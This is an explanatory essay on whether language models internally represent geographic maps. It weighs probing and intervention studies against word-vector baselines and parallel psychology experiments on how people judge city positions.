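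Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes the distinction more precise. Suppose the distances between a model's activations match the distances between cities. The model might rely on this match, or it might rely on a match between its activations and the way people use city names. In the second case, the match with real distances is a side effect, because usage follows geography.

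The difference matters when what people write doesn't match the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most continue to write "Warsaw". A model trained purely to predict text would still be predicting correctly if it output "Warsaw", even though that would be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital.

### Three things "map" can mean

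Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different claims:

- **Decodable positions:** a probe can predict where places are.
- **Detailed layout:** the relations between places hold at close range and in regions absent from the probe's training data.
- **Positions in use:** the system relies on the positions of places to answer questions.

Geographic positions can be decoded from both word vectors and transformers, though much more accurately from transformers. The precedent from 2009 onward bears mostly on whether positions can be decoded at all, and it shows conclusively that a model doesn't have to be a transformer or process context for this to be possible.

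The evidence for a detailed layout is mixed. Probes on Llama-2 recover some order within countries, clearly more than probes on word vectors do, and the best results on American places suggest that the activations contain a good deal of local detail. But no probe that Barenholtz tested could extend its map to a continent left out of its training data, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes only partly succeeded when a country was left out.

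Chu and colleagues looked for a layout inside cities without using a probe. They sorted a model's activations for different locations into ten groups by similarity alone, then checked where each group's locations were. A model that received coordinates as text but had no special spatial training produced only weak horizontal and vertical bands. A version that used arbitrary codes for grid squares produced mostly fragmented groups. These models evidently didn't turn coordinates or grid codes into a coherent city layout by themselves, but the test does not show what they had learned about named places.

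Whether a model uses the positions is a separate question, which neither a higher R² nor a finer layout can answer.

### Why decoding does not show use

A transformer that stored only the country of each city could still output the language people speak in Porto. If a researcher's probe decoded Porto's latitude from those country features, only the probe, not the model, would compute the latitude.

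Williams borrows a more extreme example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their colours might happen to match some pattern in the outside world. But nothing in the brain responds to those colours, so the match explains nothing about what the person does.

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark published their paper in October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised it in *muddles about models*. His main objection was that a real model must support other tasks, such as navigation. He also cited the 2009 and 2017 studies of word vectors as evidence that the result was not new, and doubted that language models recovered geography better than the older techniques. Barenholtz's later comparison found that transformers did recover it better.

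Gurnee and Tegmark's map places many North American cities in the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted by Marcus, suggested asking the model for the distance from one of these cities to a correctly placed one. If the model used the positions on the map, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount. Davis bet "very long odds" that the answer would not be wrong in this way.

This is a good test of whether the model uses the positions that the probe predicts, but none of the studies discussed here ran it. A correct answer would still not show that the model has no map, because the error could come from the probe. The probe is a single formula fitted to thousands of places, so it may give the wrong position for a place whose activation the model processes correctly.

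Davis also objected that the recovered map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees. This comes from the coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probe to predict. When jacob_drori used positions on a globe instead, a linear probe could predict those too.

### Pushing a city's activation around

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it inside the model and checking whether the output changes. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this for geography in *More than Correlation*. They trained probes to predict coordinates from the activations of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave the model prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and edited the activation at the end of the city's name, in the 12th of its 24 layers.

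Each edit changed the activation in 80 small steps, moving the probe's prediction either closer to the city's true position or farther from it. The later layers then processed the edited activation, and Chen and colleagues checked whether the model still named the right country.

Moving the activations away from the true positions reduced accuracy by 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving them towards the true positions raised it by only 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

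The method could also explain this result. Each step follows the gradient of the probe's error. With squared error, one of the two measures Chen and colleagues used, the gradient grows with the error, so steps get larger as they move away from the true position and smaller as they approach it. If each step changed the error by 5%, 80 steps towards the true position would shrink an error of 10 degrees to about 0.2 degrees. The same number of steps away would increase it to about 500 degrees, which is too large for any position on Earth. An edit that large might disrupt the activation in many ways besides changing its geographic content. Chen and colleagues don't say which error measure they used in this test, or report what random edits of the same size would have done.

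A related experiment did include random edits for comparison. It used a separate classifier trained to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Random edits left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, while edits towards the true position raised it and edits away from it lowered it. Moving the activation for Tokyo towards the position of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

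This is evidence that later layers respond to the information the probe detects, but only weak evidence that the information consists of coordinates, because the task was to name a country. Barenholtz's probes on two other transformers depended almost entirely on country identity, so a direction fitted to worldwide coordinates probably largely separates countries. Moving Tokyo's activation along that direction may only make it less typical of Japan and more typical of Argentina. Asking the model which of two Japanese cities is farther north would better distinguish the two explanations.

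*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a stricter standard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which sets three conditions for saying that a model represents something. A probe must be able to decode the information. Removing the information must make the model worse at a task that depends on it. And correcting the information must make the model better, since a representation can be wrong.

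GPT-Neo clearly meets the decoding condition. The drop in accuracy suggests that it also meets the removal condition, unless the edits simply broke the activation. The gain of 0.18 points barely supports the correction condition, because about half of the model's original answers were wrong, which left room for a much larger gain.

Static vectors can meet only the decoding condition. A researcher can edit the word2vec vector for Tokyo, but there are no later layers to process it and no answer that could change. The researcher could compute an analogy or a nearest neighbour from the edited vector, but this would test a procedure that the researcher added. Evidence that a language model uses geographic information would therefore support the claim of a map in a way that evidence from word vectors cannot.

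### Which structure does the model rely on?

Williams criticizes Chen and colleagues for scoring the model on whether it named the true country, although GPT-Neo was trained only to predict the most probable next word. The more important criticism is that they changed only the match between the activations and real positions. To show that the model relies on this match, they would also have to test the rival explanation that it relies on patterns of word use.

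Williams proposes an experiment that does both. A researcher would adjust a model's activations in two ways, once to fit the real world more closely and once to fit the statistics of text, then see which adjustment improves the model's answers more. The two adjustments must differ, so the test needs cases where the statistics of text don't match the real world. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Improvement would mean more probable words for a model trained only to predict text, and more accurate answers for one later trained on human ratings, because the raters rewarded accuracy.

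A model's use of geographic information is also not enough to establish that it has a map. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) in which a language model seemed to find capitals by adding a vector to its activation for the country. When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The procedure closely resembles the word2vec arithmetic that leads from Paris to Rome. The experiment shows a transformer using a geographic relation that contains no information about where any of these places are.

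### Street networks and described scenes

The clearest example of a model using a map is a version of GPT2-XL trained on random walks through Manhattan, described in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). The researchers found a direction in the model's activations for each intersection. They added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a legal move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. These tests recovered the street map, so the model had learned where each move leads from each intersection.

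Among these directions, intersections with the same legal moves cluster together, while intersections that are close on the map have only a weaker tendency to be similar. The map the model uses is more a network of connections than a plane with coordinates. A researcher who looked only for latitude and longitude might therefore miss it, and being able to decode coordinates from a model would not show that the model uses them.

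It is unclear how far this result extends to models trained on ordinary text. The Manhattan model had to predict moves, which calls for an accurate street plan, whereas predicting the next word of a novel or a news story seldom does.

Other recent interventions involve spatial relations between objects, not the positions of real places. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". They report that adding the direction for a spatial relation to the activations of a Llama 3.2 model influenced its answers. Since the prompts contain the relation words, and a test counted as a success if the output contained the intended word, the direction may partly encode the word "above" rather than a position in space.

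*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the most important spatial features from its activations reduced accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on tasks that required carrying out a spatial program. Removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses spatial information in these tasks, but not that it uses a stored map of the world.

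*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) deals more directly with geography. It uses phrases such as "located two hundred miles from the city of" with 249 place names, and replaces some of the model's activations with those from a version of the phrase that uses "near". In the preliminary results, one strong effect appeared in the first layers at the last word of the distance, such as "hundred". This probably reflects how the model processes numbers rather than where it places the cities.

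A model can seem to have the better map when judged by a probe alone, yet give less accurate answers about places. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) compared two ways of training a model on the relations between places. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, produced more accurate predictions of distance and direction than continued training on text did, but a probe recovered the places' coordinates less clearly from the fine-tuned model.

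### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem a decade before the debate about transformers. Louwerse and Zwaan had recovered a rough map from newspapers, but this did not show that people use word statistics when they think about places. Earlier studies had compared the recovered maps with maps people drew, but drawing is a spatial task, so it could favour spatial memory.

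Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013), in *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*, therefore used a task with words. They showed 93 students in Memphis pairs of names from the 50 largest American cities and asked whether the two cities were close together. Some students saw the names one above the other, and the rest saw them side by side. Half of the arrangements matched the map (Seattle to the left of Boston, for example), and the other half reversed it.

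They then tested whether two factors predicted how quickly the students answered: the difference in the cities' latitude or longitude, and how often the two names appear together, in that order, in Google's web text. The table gives the p-values. A low value means the relationship would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| | Difference in position | Frequency of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| One above the other, as on a map | < 0.001 | 0.50 |
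| One above the other, reversed | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Side by side, as on a map | 0.002 | 0.26 |
| Side by side, reversed | 0.002 | 0.044 |

Position predicted response times in every arrangement, but word frequency predicted them only when the arrangement was reversed. Tillman and colleagues conclude that people rely on a mental picture when the layout makes that easy, and also use language statistics when it does not.

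The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. One of the two significant results for frequency is barely significant, and the paper does not test whether frequency mattered more in the reversed arrangements than in the others. The frequency measure also doesn't correct for how common each name is, so students may have answered faster about New York and Los Angeles because both names are familiar. And a relationship between response times and true position does not show that people used a mental picture, since they could have learned the positions in some other way.

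Gatti and colleagues later compared the two explanations more directly, using positions computed from word vectors. When 43 Italian students chose the more northerly of two cities, true latitude better predicted whether they answered correctly, but latitude computed from word vectors was slightly better at predicting how quickly they answered. The same pattern appeared when 41 other students named a city marked on a map. In that task, the word-vector positions had a small advantage in predicting response times, and each set of positions explained at most 2% of the variation.

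These experiments come closer to Williams's proposal than most of the work on transformers, because they test real positions and text-based positions as rival explanations of the same answers. They are still correlational, because the experimenters could not edit the students' memories.

### Reporting word vectors alongside the transformer

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a map. The transformers' advantage could come from a more sophisticated record of word associations or from "something of a different kind", and the comparison can't fully distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes. Averaged word vectors ignore word order, so they probably underestimate how much associations alone could achieve.

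The practical proposal is that anyone who publishes a decoding result should also run the same analysis on static vectors for the same items, and report both the size and the kind of the transformer's advantage. The kind matters because the transformer might only sort places into countries more accurately, or might recover structure that associations do not provide. To tell these apart, Barenholtz suggests leaving whole groups out of the training data, or choosing items whose real location differs from what their names and neighbouring words suggest.

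The standard applies beyond geography. Barenholtz also tested a claim that language models represent pain, using sentences that describe painful situations and similar sentences that do not. An independent review had concluded that vocabulary did not explain the difference, because simple word-based methods separated the two groups with a score of at most 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged word vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88. The language models scored higher, at 0.91 to 1.00, but the gap was much smaller than the simple methods had suggested.

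The gap between static word vectors and a transformer in decoding geography depends on which static vectors are used and how accuracy is measured, so a useful report would include more than one set of vectors and more than one measure. If static vectors match the transformer, the decoding result gives no reason to think that the transformer has learned anything more. Even if the transformer does better, a richer set of associations could still explain the difference.
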